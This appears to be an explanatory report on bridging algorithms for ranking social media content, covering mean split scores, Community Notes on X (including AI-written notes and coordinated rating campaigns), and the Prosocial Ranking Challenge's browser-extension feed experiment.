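Suppose there are 50 greens and 50 blues, and each party has 30 homeowners and 20 renters. Every homeowner approves a comment about housing and no renter does. Approval is 60% in both parties, so the comment scores 0.36 under the product formula and 0.60 under the minimum formula. If the same 100 people are grouped by housing instead, approval is 100% among homeowners and zero among renters, so both formulas give zero.

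Their remedy is to let the comments themselves define the groups. To score comment x, take another comment y and divide everyone into those who approve y and those who don't. Work out how well x does with both groups, repeat for every other comment, and average the results:

score(x) = average over all comments y of b(x, y)

Here b is any formula for scoring a single split, such as the product or the minimum of the two groups' approval rates. Suppose six people vote and two approve y. One of those two also approves x, as do three of the other four. The approval rates for x are 1/2 and 3/4, so the product is 0.375 and the minimum is 0.5. If y were a comment that divides renters from homeowners, grouping people by their votes on y would create the split that was not visible from party labels.

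They call these scores mean split functions, and they prove that no other kind of score satisfies three conditions. The scores must depend only on how people vote, not on who they are. Copying every voter the same number of times must leave the scores unchanged. A score from two pooled sets of comments must be the average of the scores from each set, weighted by the set's size. The first two conditions are hard to object to, but most of the result follows from the third, which more or less requires averaging from the start. The third condition also means that the score uses only two comments at a time, so it can't distinguish a population with two hostile camps from one with many scattered opinions.

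For the formula b, Blair and colleagues propose a modified product, which they call pairwise disagreement:

b(x, y) = 4 × (share of all voters who approve both x and y) × (share who approve x but not y)

It counts connections, as the Polis product does, but it doesn't depend on how the people who rejected x are spread between the groups. Its average over all comments is the sum, over every pair of people who approve x, of the share of comments on which those two voted differently. A comment scores well if many people who agree on little else approve it.

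Up to a constant, this score equals the comment's approval rate squared, multiplied by the average disagreement among its approvers. Squaring the approval rate gives popularity a lot of weight. If 60% of people approve a comment and they disagree with each other on 30% of the other comments, the result is 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.108. To match that, a comment with 40% approval would need approvers who disagree on more than two-thirds of the other comments. The researchers also define scores that take the lower of the two approval rates on each split and average them across splits, which is similar to Remesh's approach but without fixed groups.

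### Tests on French voters and a wage debate

Blair and colleagues tested the scores on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which about 2,600 voters in 2002 and 2,800 in 2007 marked every candidate they approved of. In 2007, pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum both ranked François Bayrou first, a centrist with 47% approval. The Polis method ranked him 11th out of 12 and put Arlette Laguiller, a Trotskyist, first, because of how the voters happened to cluster. Bayrou had more approvers than Laguiller, and his disagreed with each other more than hers did, so it is hard to think of a sense of "bridging" in which she should rank above him.

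The 2002 results were less one-sided. The Polis method and the averaged minimum ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval from a varied set of voters. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval from a less varied set. Its top five were in exact order of approval (40%, 36%, 33%, 30% and 29%). Disagreement among approvers varied too little between candidates to change that order, so on these data the score added little to a count of approvals.

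The researchers then deleted votes at random and compared each method's ranking with the one it had produced from the full data. Both new scores held up well, but the Polis method deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half the votes remained. When the deletions imitated how Polis decides which comments to show people, the Polis method's ranking at low vote counts was negatively correlated with its full-data ranking in both elections. Real Polis conversations are very sparse, with participants casting only 15.5% of the possible votes in the median public dataset.

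This test measures only stability, and a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. The simulation also clustered the voters once, while Polis updates its clusters as votes come in. But the instability probably arises because the score depends heavily on a single clustering step, and any feed with one fixed map of its users would have the same weakness.

A platform can also hedge by using more than one model of the divide. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Andrew Konya and colleagues looked for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could share. They kept statements whose approval exceeded a threshold in every one of a set of demographic groups. They then added statements that scored well on the algorithm behind Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checks on X. That algorithm infers a divide from the ratings.

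### Pets, platitudes and missed divides

The garden photographs came first in the table of posts. This illustrates the most obvious way a bridging score can fail, which is that the posts everyone approves of may have nothing to do with what divides them. Ovadya and Thorburn worry about cat memes and puppy videos, which would win wide approval from diverse users but do nothing for political discourse. Revel and colleagues imagine a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts to win approval from both sides are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both. A bridging feed there could fill up with posts about Allen and crowd out everything else the fans came to read.

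A platform can limit this by comparing posts only with others of the same kind, such as a post about immigration with other political posts. The trial's Diverse Approval ranker did this by replacing civic posts with other civic posts. This approach doesn't help when the political posts themselves lack substance.

Vague wording should help a post score well, since people who disagree can each read it in a way they approve of. Blair and colleagues also ran their scores on a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 comments. The top comment under pairwise disagreement, with 72% approval, was noncommittal. It begins "Something needs to be done to address income inequality" and calls the policy a good if imperfect start. The top comment under the averaged minimum, with 63% approval, was blunter: no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage. The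 researchers suggest giving platitudes less weight when defining the splits, but a platitude could still win.

One comment is little evidence that ambiguity helps a post bridge, and the best evidence so far suggests otherwise. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected to find that ambiguous proposals bridge better, but did not. They measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text implies. For example, people may disagree about whether the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" permits a student to use AI to quiz herself on the course material. If x is the share of raters who say it does, the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when nine in ten do, and 1 when the raters split evenly. The rule's ambiguity is the average disagreement over many cases. Because this would take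 an enormous number of human judgments, they had language models invent the cases and act as the raters.

They applied the measure to four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each comment's bridging score was the lower of the two groups' agreement rates. Ambiguity was not significantly associated with bridging in any of the four conversations, and varying the number of votes a comment needed for inclusion did not reveal a stable positive association.

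They also looked at statements from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts common positions for small groups. In groups that began with members on both sides of a question, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral when the statements were more ambiguous. The number who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without winning over opponents, perhaps because opponents wanted to know what they would be agreeing to.

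This counts in favour of bridging scores, but the measure is noisy. Dong and colleagues compared it with human raters on only one set of texts, 20 university speech policies, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48. Noise of that size could hide a modest link. The analysis also didn't account for other differences between comments, such as length. And the commenters were trying to influence a policy, not to reach the top of a feed. If a platform rewarded bridging, some writers would study what wins approval from both sides, as they now study what wins replies, and nobody knows what they would come up with. They might also use fake accounts to supply the missing side's approval.

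The mean split approach can miss divides even when nobody is gaming the system. It can find a split between renters and homeowners only if someone has posted a comment that separates them. It then averages that split with all the others, so if only 1 comment in 54 exposes the divide, that comment contributes under 2% of the score. Blair and colleagues suggest weighting comments by how substantial they are, with the help of moderators or a language model, but someone would then have to decide which disagreements matter.

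### Who gets left out

Even a perfect measure of cross-group appeal could produce a poor set of posts, because it scores each post separately and the top few may all please the same people. Revel and colleagues, who were mostly at Meta, illustrate this with six users, three red and three blue, and a platform with room for three comments. Suppose one red user and one blue user approve comments A, B and C. The other two reds approve only D, and the other two blues approve only E.

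| Comment | Approval among reds | Approval among blues | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The bridging rule picks A, B and C, which only the two moderates approve of. The other four users see nothing they approve of, even though D and E each have as many supporters as A.

Revel and colleagues borrow a safeguard called justified representation from the theory of electing committees. If a platform picks k comments for n users, any group of at least n/k users who all approve some comment must include at least one person who approves a picked comment. Here n/k is 2, so the pair of reds and the pair of blues both qualify. The platform chooses the highest-scoring set that meets this condition, which is D, E and any one of A, B and C. Everyone has a comment they approve of, but the total bridging score drops from 1 to 1/3.

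The loss is usually much smaller than that. Revel and colleagues show that it is typically negligible when users' opinions fall into a few clusters. In their tests on comments about campus protests, the condition substantially improved representation without making the conversation worse on their other measures. One reason the loss is so small is that when they picked eight comments, one or two were typically enough to satisfy the condition, so any comments could fill the remaining places.

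Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared a wider range of rules for selecting opinions, using Remesh discussions of the right to protest. For each rule, they measured the share of participants who approved of none of the selected opinions. They concentrated on two controversial questions, for which more than a fifth of participants approved of none of five opinions picked at random.

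Picking the opinions with the most approvals did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse, because the most popular opinions tend to have the same supporters. The bridging rule, which scored each opinion by its lowest approval rate across political groups, consistently left fewer people out than picking the most-approved opinions. As designed, it also found the opinions with the broadest support across groups. But it typically left more people unrepresented than rules built on justified representation, especially when there was room for only a few opinions. Hafid and colleagues call it "a strong compromise", with the drawback that it requires data on people's political leanings. Justified representation uses only the votes, so it can account for whatever groups a topic creates.

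The comparison covered only two controversial questions, and a model had filled in most of the votes because each participant rated only a few opinions. The researchers repeated the comparison on complete votes from a British citizens' assembly, but they had to leave out the bridging rule because the public data lacked political labels, so its place in the ranking is based only on the Remesh data.

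A low bridging score also matters less in a feed than in a report that has room for five opinions. A feed contains many more posts, it differs from person to person, and the bridging score would normally be one term among several. The two reds who like only D could therefore still see it because they follow its author. But D would have little chance of reaching people who don't already agree with it. How much reach it loses depends on the weight the platform gives the bridging term.

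## Where is bridging already used, and how well does it work?

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes on X, which uses it to choose fact-checks rather than the posts in a feed. Volunteer contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under the post for everyone only if it has diverse approval, meaning that contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

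Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that one side could satisfy by turning out in greater numbers. Twitter replaced that rule with bridging in March 2022. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders know far more about this system than about any platform's feed.

### How a note gets published

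Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method while they worked at Twitter. The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who rates nearly everything helpful. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, fₙ, are single numbers whose product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's score, iₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint.

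The system starts with a mostly empty table of who rated which notes and searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings. People who consistently rate the same notes similarly get similar viewpoint numbers. In practice, the resulting scale matches left and right fairly closely, even though the system has no data on who is on the left or the right. Unlike Polis, it doesn't sort people into groups.

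The search minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

total of (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalty on the note's score is five times the penalty on its viewpoint. The model therefore attributes support to viewpoint where it can, and a note scores high only if it has support that viewpoint can't explain. If all of a note's support comes from people who think alike, its score stays low.

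According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must currently have a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several further checks, to be published. Suppose two notes have 100 ratings each, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and greens have a viewpoint of 0.5 and blues −0.5.

| Note | "Helpful" among greens | "Helpful" among blues | "Helpful" overall | Score iₙ | Viewpoint fₙ | Published? |
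|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one side | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | 1.0 | No |
| Liked moderately by both | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.1 | Yes |

Ignoring the penalties, the score is the midpoint of the two groups' averages, minus the baseline. The first note scores (1 + 0)/2 − 0.2 = 0.30, and the second scores (0.8 + 0.7)/2 − 0.2 = 0.55. The viewpoint term accounts for the gap between the groups. The old 84% rule would have published the first note and held back the second.

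The penalty also makes the score depend on how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte calculates that its effect is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

score = average support × ratings / (ratings + 9)

With 100 ratings, the second note's score shrinks from 0.55 to 0.50, and the note still passes. With 10 ratings from the same mix of people, the score would be 0.29, and the note would need 24 ratings to reach 0.40. This shrinkage keeps a bad note from passing on a few lucky early ratings. Oddly, it also means that another "helpful" rating from someone who leans the same way as the note can lower the note's score.

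In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They presumably kept out some trolls, but they couldn't easily distinguish trolls from honest raters who were persistently in the minority. X now recalculates every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks before it locks.

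A single number per person describes opinions only crudely. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second number barely improved the predictions, and X still uses only one number, so the problem Blair and colleagues found with fixed groups applies here too.

### What a note does to a post

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme, showing some people a misleading tweet alone and others the same tweet with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But Twitter used that survey to choose among several candidate algorithms, so some of the chosen algorithm's lead was probably luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

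Democrats and Republicans also both found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful than the alternatives, which is what a bridging score should achieve. The difference was about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. A gap between the parties remained, with nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans finding the chosen notes helpful.

Twitter then ran an A/B test during normal use, and people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts underneath. Later work from outside the company also found that notes reduced engagement. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts without notes that had been spreading in the same way. Reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached.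 Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds of an author deleting the post.

These effects are large, but they begin only when the note appears. By then, according to Laprevotte, a post has typically received roughly 80% of its engagement. If a note halves the remaining 20%, total engagement falls by only about 10%. This may be why Chuai and colleagues, in a separate study, found that Twitter's rollout of the notes had only a limited effect on engagement with misinformation across the platform.

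Published notes seem to be accurate where someone has checked them. Medical professionals found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case because notes can cite authoritative sources, and the figure may not hold for notes about what a politician meant.

### Why most notes never appear

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 had the status "helpful", 4.0% had "not helpful", and the other 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. X published 91,670, or about 11%, of the 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. The average published note appears 26 hours after the post.

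Volunteers can be discouraged when their notes aren't published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been falling since May 2024. Most people's first note is not published, and people whose first note was published were far more likely to write another.

Many of the missing notes run out of raters, so polarization doesn't explain all of them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that met all of the main algorithm's conditions except the score. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from established contributors after the first day.

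Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as that for five notes X has already published, on eight measures that include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of X's data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen users, whose ratings are a useful check because these users didn't seek out the post. They rated the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X published. So X could publish considerably more notes, and sooner, with a modest loss of quality.

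More ratings won't help a note that people really disagree about. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, raises the objection that bridging favours topics people can agree on and may neglect verifiably false but contentious claims. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), some researchers go further and argue that the algorithm can't moderate the most polarized posts, perhaps by design. This seems right, because if most of one side believes a false claim, a note correcting it is badly needed but has little chance of winning that side's approval.

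### Organized raters

Requiring agreement from both sides makes it harder to force a bad note through, because a crowd of like-minded accounts isn't enough. But Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that small coordinated groups could still push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes past the core algorithm's threshold. X has since added countermeasures.

Blocking a good note is easier, because either side can nearly veto it. In Laprevotte's tests of the existing approach, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could promote only 4.0%. Under Laprevotte's own rule, suppression by one account falls to 5.6%, but promotion by five rises to 17.7%.

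Some people organize votes against notes they dislike. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner had posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and it lost that status about a day later. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other. This doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the note to lose its status, because notes can also lose it as ordinary ratings come in later, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

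### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate under the same algorithm. A new AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. Its daily limit then depends on the share of its notes that are published minus the share that are rejected. A writer at 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and a writer at 20% may submit 500.

Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, report that the number of notes reaching "helpful" status each day has risen by 86% since then. AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but not all of it. The figure includes notes written by people as well as by AI, and in November 2025 X also introduced a second scoring model that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

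In June 2026, X's own AI writer, which uses Grok models, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached "helpful" status, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. It uses so few partly because it withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no human-written note at all, and 30% had no AI-written one.

X trained one of the Grok models on what Community Notes contributors had previously found helpful. This is the first large test of what happens when a writer learns to write what a bridging algorithm scores highly. A note has to correct a particular claim and cite a source, which leaves less room for platitudes than an ordinary post.

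Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an independent AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters thought the AI's notes used more neutral language and better sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political middle scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and raters on the left favored them by nearly as much. The advantage was only about 0.01 among raters on the right, so "higher across the spectrum" is true but overstates how broad the advantage was.

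Even though raters preferred the AI notes, X published only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. During the study, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). The comparison is also based on raters' opinions of the notes, not on whether the notes were correct.

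### Other platforms

Meta began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, using the algorithm that X had made public, and ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the company has fully launched the feature only in the United States and is testing it in 16 Latin American countries. Adding a note on Meta's platforms doesn't reduce the post's reach. TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

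There is much less evidence about these versions. Laprevotte reports that Meta had published 6% of proposed notes. Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, how to choose countries where it should not introduce notes. The board offered criteria but called its advice conditional, because there was too little testing and detailed data on how the algorithm behaves in practice. A method based on finding one main divide may well behave differently in a country with several, and X's American results can't show whether it does.

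### Ordinary posts and comments

X has taken only a first step toward using bridging on everything people post. In June 2025 it began a pilot with a small group of American contributors, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). When early likes suggested that a post might appeal across viewpoints, the app asked some of the contributors to rate it and say why they liked it, for instance because it was funny or helped to unify people on a polarizing topic. X planned to use the answers to build an open-source algorithm for finding such posts.

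On 24 July 2025 X started a pilot that labelled posts that were rated well (The Express Tribune, *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*). Only people in the pilot could see the labels, and X's announcement described the algorithm as "very basic" (quoted in *X is changing Community Notes to show posts liked by users*, 2025). The ratings didn't affect how many people saw a post, though X said they might one day help to "spotlight" posts, according to Social Media Today. X does not appear to have published any results since. The pilot tested labels, so it could not have shown what happens when a platform reorders a feed.

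Leaked internal documents show that Facebook tested diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments. Comments are a natural place to try the idea, because a popular post can have thousands of them and most readers see only the top few. But the leaked documents are weaker evidence than a published experiment, because outsiders can't check how Facebook decided which users differed from each other, what else changed at the same time, or whether any improvement lasted. Even if the top comments did improve, that wouldn't show whether readers felt differently about their opponents.

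### From notes to feeds

Community Notes can be selective because posts can appear without notes, and it withholds about nine notes in ten. A feed, however, has to fill every place as soon as someone opens the app. If it waited for two dozen ratings from both sides, many posts would be old before they qualified, so a bridging feed would have to rely on predictions or weaker evidence.

Contributors also answer a narrow question, whether a note helps people understand a post, and they can follow a link to check the note. A like on an ordinary post might mean agreement, amusement or loyalty to a friend. Approval from a diverse group is therefore better evidence about a fact-check than about an ordinary post.

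Agreement about a note also doesn't require goodwill. Wojcik and colleagues cite research that found contributors tend to rate content from the opposing political side. A Democrat who enjoys exposing Republicans' mistakes can write an accurate note that Republicans grudgingly accept, without either side liking the other any better.

In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) examined how contributors rated notes around the switch to bridging in March 2022. They found that moderation became less polarized afterwards, but the contributors are a small group of volunteers doing a particular job. The surveys and experiments on ordinary readers measured whether they believed or shared a claim, and a person can stop sharing a false story about the other party while disliking that party as much as before. To test whether a bridging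 feed reduces hostility, researchers would need to change what people see and then ask them how they feel about the other side.

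## How can outsiders test a new feed on platforms they do not run?

The most direct way to test a new feed is an A/B test on the platform itself, but outsiders need the company's permission, and companies rarely grant it. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compared the alternatives in *Open Platform Field Experiments*. Researchers can show people posts in a questionnaire, build a mock platform or simulate users on a computer. These methods give them tight control, but the setting is artificial. Researchers can also post from their own accounts on a real platform, which is more realistic, but then they can't control the ranking. A browser extension can change a real person's feed without the platform's help, but only on that person's screen.

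### Intercepting the feed

A browser extension is a small program that can change the pages people see, with their permission. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used one to hide toxic posts, and Milli and colleagues used one to collect tweets. Re-ranking a feed while someone waits for it is harder. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues explain how to do it in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), drawing on their ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X.

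When someone opens X, the page requests posts from X's server and turns the list it receives into a visible feed. Piccardi and colleagues recommend that a browser extension reorder the posts before the page displays them, rather than move them around on the screen afterward. Their extension replaces the browser function that requests data with a modified version. When a list of posts arrives, the modified function holds it, sends it to the researchers' server, waits for the new order, and passes the result to the page as if it had come straight from X. The page then displays the feed as usual, with working buttons. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes the same sequence for the experiment itself.

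A browser extension can easily move a post down the feed, but moving one up is harder because the extension receives only posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform selected them for engagement, even the calmest of these may be fairly angry. Researchers can get around this by adding posts, which they can write themselves, collect from a list of public accounts or copy from other participants' feeds. Posts they write need realistic replies and working buttons, and posts copied from another participant's feed may expose private information.

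The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X together. Its software could also add posts, which earlier extensions could not do, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Each algorithm under test, called a ranker, received a list of posts and returned a new list. Given posts A, B, C and D, a ranker might reorder them as D, A, C, B, or it might remove D and insert a new post, Q, to return A, Q, B, C.

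The extension fetched one slate, or batch, when the page loaded:

| Platform | Posts in a slate | Comments or replies in a slate |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50, or all available |
| Reddit | 50 | all available |
| Facebook | 10, then another 35 | 50, or all available |

Facebook sends posts in groups of five, so waiting for 50 would have left people looking at an empty page. The extension therefore handled ten posts first and fetched the other 35 in the background. A post in the second group could not move into the first, however highly a ranker scored it. Anyone who scrolled past the end of the slate saw posts in the platform's own order. Posts with no text also kept their original positions, although Facebook's automatic descriptions of pictures often provided text for the rankers to score.

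Software that reads and rewrites people's feeds would be useful to a propagandist. According to Stray's slides for *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the team offers its software to researchers but has not made it public. The slides also describe encrypting the data and storing email addresses in a separate table so that the engineers running the system could not see anything sensitive.

### Making everyone wait equally

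Re-ranking a feed takes time. If only the treated participants had to wait, they might use Facebook less because of the delay, and the researchers would wrongly blame the new ranking. The trial's server therefore returned every feed after a fixed 500 milliseconds, including the control group's feeds, which it left in their original order.

The January 2024 call for entries gave rankers a limit of 100 milliseconds, which was later raised to 500. Under the 500-millisecond limit, teams could assume that a language model with 7 billion parameters had time to process about 300 posts, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rankers met this limit more than 95% of the time. Fetching the posts took longer, so the total wait was about one to two seconds on most platforms. That is probably tolerable, since the wait in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues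 was about three seconds and only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned it in a survey afterwards.

A sudden slowdown might still have led people to remove the extension, so the team increased the delay steadily from zero to 1,200 milliseconds over each person's first two weeks. Nobody's feed changed during those weeks, which gave the researchers a record of how each person normally used the platforms.

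Equal delays make the arms comparable. But everyone in the trial, including the control group, used a slightly slower platform than usual, so the trial didn't quite match ordinary use.

### What the extension could not reach

The largest gap in outsiders' testing is on phones, because security features in mobile apps prevent outsiders from intercepting traffic and app stores don't allow modified copies of the big platforms' apps. The trial accepted people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so someone at that threshold would have seen the ordinary feed for the other 70%. Stray's team has since built a proof of concept for Android.

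The extension also left advertisements in place and never sent them to the rankers. More importantly, it changed only the participants' own feeds. Fewer than 7,000 people, spread across three large platforms, received an altered feed, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for them. The trial could therefore test how a different selection of posts affects readers, but not Ovadya's argument about what ranking rewards people for writing.

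Piccardi and colleagues warn that if an extension pushes certain posts down, people will engage with them less, and the platform's algorithm may then select fewer of them. Part of any measured effect could come from that change in selection.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate extensions as weak on control and ease of use, because a platform update can break them without warning. These ratings are their own judgments on a three-point scale. The researchers see more promise in open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run a feed algorithm themselves. Several members of the trial's team are now building feeds for Bluesky, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

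### A contest for algorithms

On 18 January 2024, CHAI published a call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with $60,000 in prizes. Up to ten finalists would receive $1,000 each, and those who delivered a version ready for real users would share another $50,000. The organizers expected to spend about $50,000 on participants for each ranker and offered to test up to five.

Entrants had to give a plausible theory of how their ranker would affect people, and a reason to expect an effect large enough to detect. The change also had to be desirable, and the software fast and secure. Rankers also had to avoid making people want to leave the study, because if one arm lost more people than another, the remaining participants might no longer be comparable. This rule probably favoured mild changes over drastic ones.

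The Prosocial Ranking Challenge drew 21 entries and in May announced eight finalists, picked by a panel of academic judges. One unsuccessful finalist, Jana Lasser, proposed a warning against further scrolling when the feed had nothing good left. Another, Alex Moehring, proposed ranking links to low-credibility news sites lower. A third proposal used language models to play people with different political views.

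Three finalists won places in the trial. Challenging Stereotypes inserts posts that defy expectations about either party, Diverse Approval inserts political posts that both sides should value, and Add News inserts reports from reliable outlets. The Diverse Approval team included Thorburn, Milli and, at the finalist stage, Ovadya, so some of the people who developed the idea of bridging also entered a ranker based on it.

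The organizers chose the other two rankers themselves. "Uprank Bridging" moves constructive posts up, and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moves hostile ones down. Both use classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which partly funded these two arms and whose staff are among the paper's authors. The organizers chose these rankers because they are simple, since they only reorder posts, and because researchers already use similar classifiers widely.

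One of the technologies the trial tested belonged to a funder, though the paper declares no competing interests. One of the judges, Magdalena Wojcieszak, was also on the winning Add News team, and Stray worked on that ranker too. The organizers had promised in their call to anonymize entries and to exclude judges from decisions where they had a conflict. These connections are relevant to how the five rankers were chosen, but they could not affect which participants received which ranker, because the software assigned them at random.

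### Finding the participants

The organizers had budgeted $20 for each installation, based on an earlier study that recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2022. During the 2024 election campaign, advertisements cost $50 to $90 per installation, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. The organizers turned to more than a dozen market research firms, which showed a short screening survey to as many people as they could. To qualify, people had to use Facebook, X or Reddit in Chrome on a computer. The organizers offered those who qualified $10 for two later surveys, plus a chance to win $500.

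| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Qualified and expressed interest | 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey (baseline) | 16,823 |
| Entered the final sample | 9,386 |
| Answered the pre-election survey (midline) | 5,700 |
| Answered the January survey (endline) | 3,739 |

About four in five of the people who qualified never installed the extension, and almost half of those who installed it removed it within a week. The organizers suspect that many were confused about when they would be paid, since the money came months later. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or at least $42 for each person in the final sample, and over 80% of that went to finding people rather than paying them for surveys. For a few weeks, the project used nearly all the capacity of the American market research industry. The software cost about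 another $400,000, and the whole project cost almost $1 million. Besides Jigsaw, the funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Project Liberty and the DALHAP Foundation.

To enter the final sample, a person had to complete the baseline survey and keep the extension for at least a week. Re-ranking never began before a person's fifteenth day, so no ranker could have affected who qualified. Later departures posed a greater risk of bias. If Add News had driven away the angriest people, for example, those who stayed would have looked calmer as a group even if the ranker had calmed no one.

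The researchers found no sign that the rankers affected who answered the later surveys. In the control group, 53.4% completed at least one of these surveys, and the rate among treated participants was 0.3 percentage points higher. No arm differed from the control group by more than about two points. People whose background and earlier answers suggested they would respond were equally likely to do so with or without a ranker.

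The survey results rest on roughly 5,000 people, about 53% of the final sample of 9,386, because someone who answered only the baseline survey provides no evidence of change. The data on time spent cover many more. Some of the 5,700 midline answers received must therefore have come from people outside the final sample. A software bug made the shortfall worse by sending midline emails to only a third of users until the day before the election.

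The participants also differed from typical Americans. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, 43% had a college degree, and all were willing, for a small payment, to let researchers read and alter their feeds.

### Who got which feed, and for how long

The extension randomly assigned each person to a group, with a two-in-seven chance of the control group and a one-in-seven chance of each of the five other arms. Making the control group twice as large as the others makes sense because every ranker is compared with it.

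| Arm | People | Start on X and Reddit | Start on Facebook | Days running by 10 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,729 | – | – | – |
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | 6 September | 6 September | 126 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | 6 September | 6 September | 126 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | 6 October | 21 October | 96 (Facebook 81) |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | 5 October | 21 October | 97 (Facebook 81) |
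| Add News | 1,444 | 5 October | 21 October | 97 (Facebook 81) |

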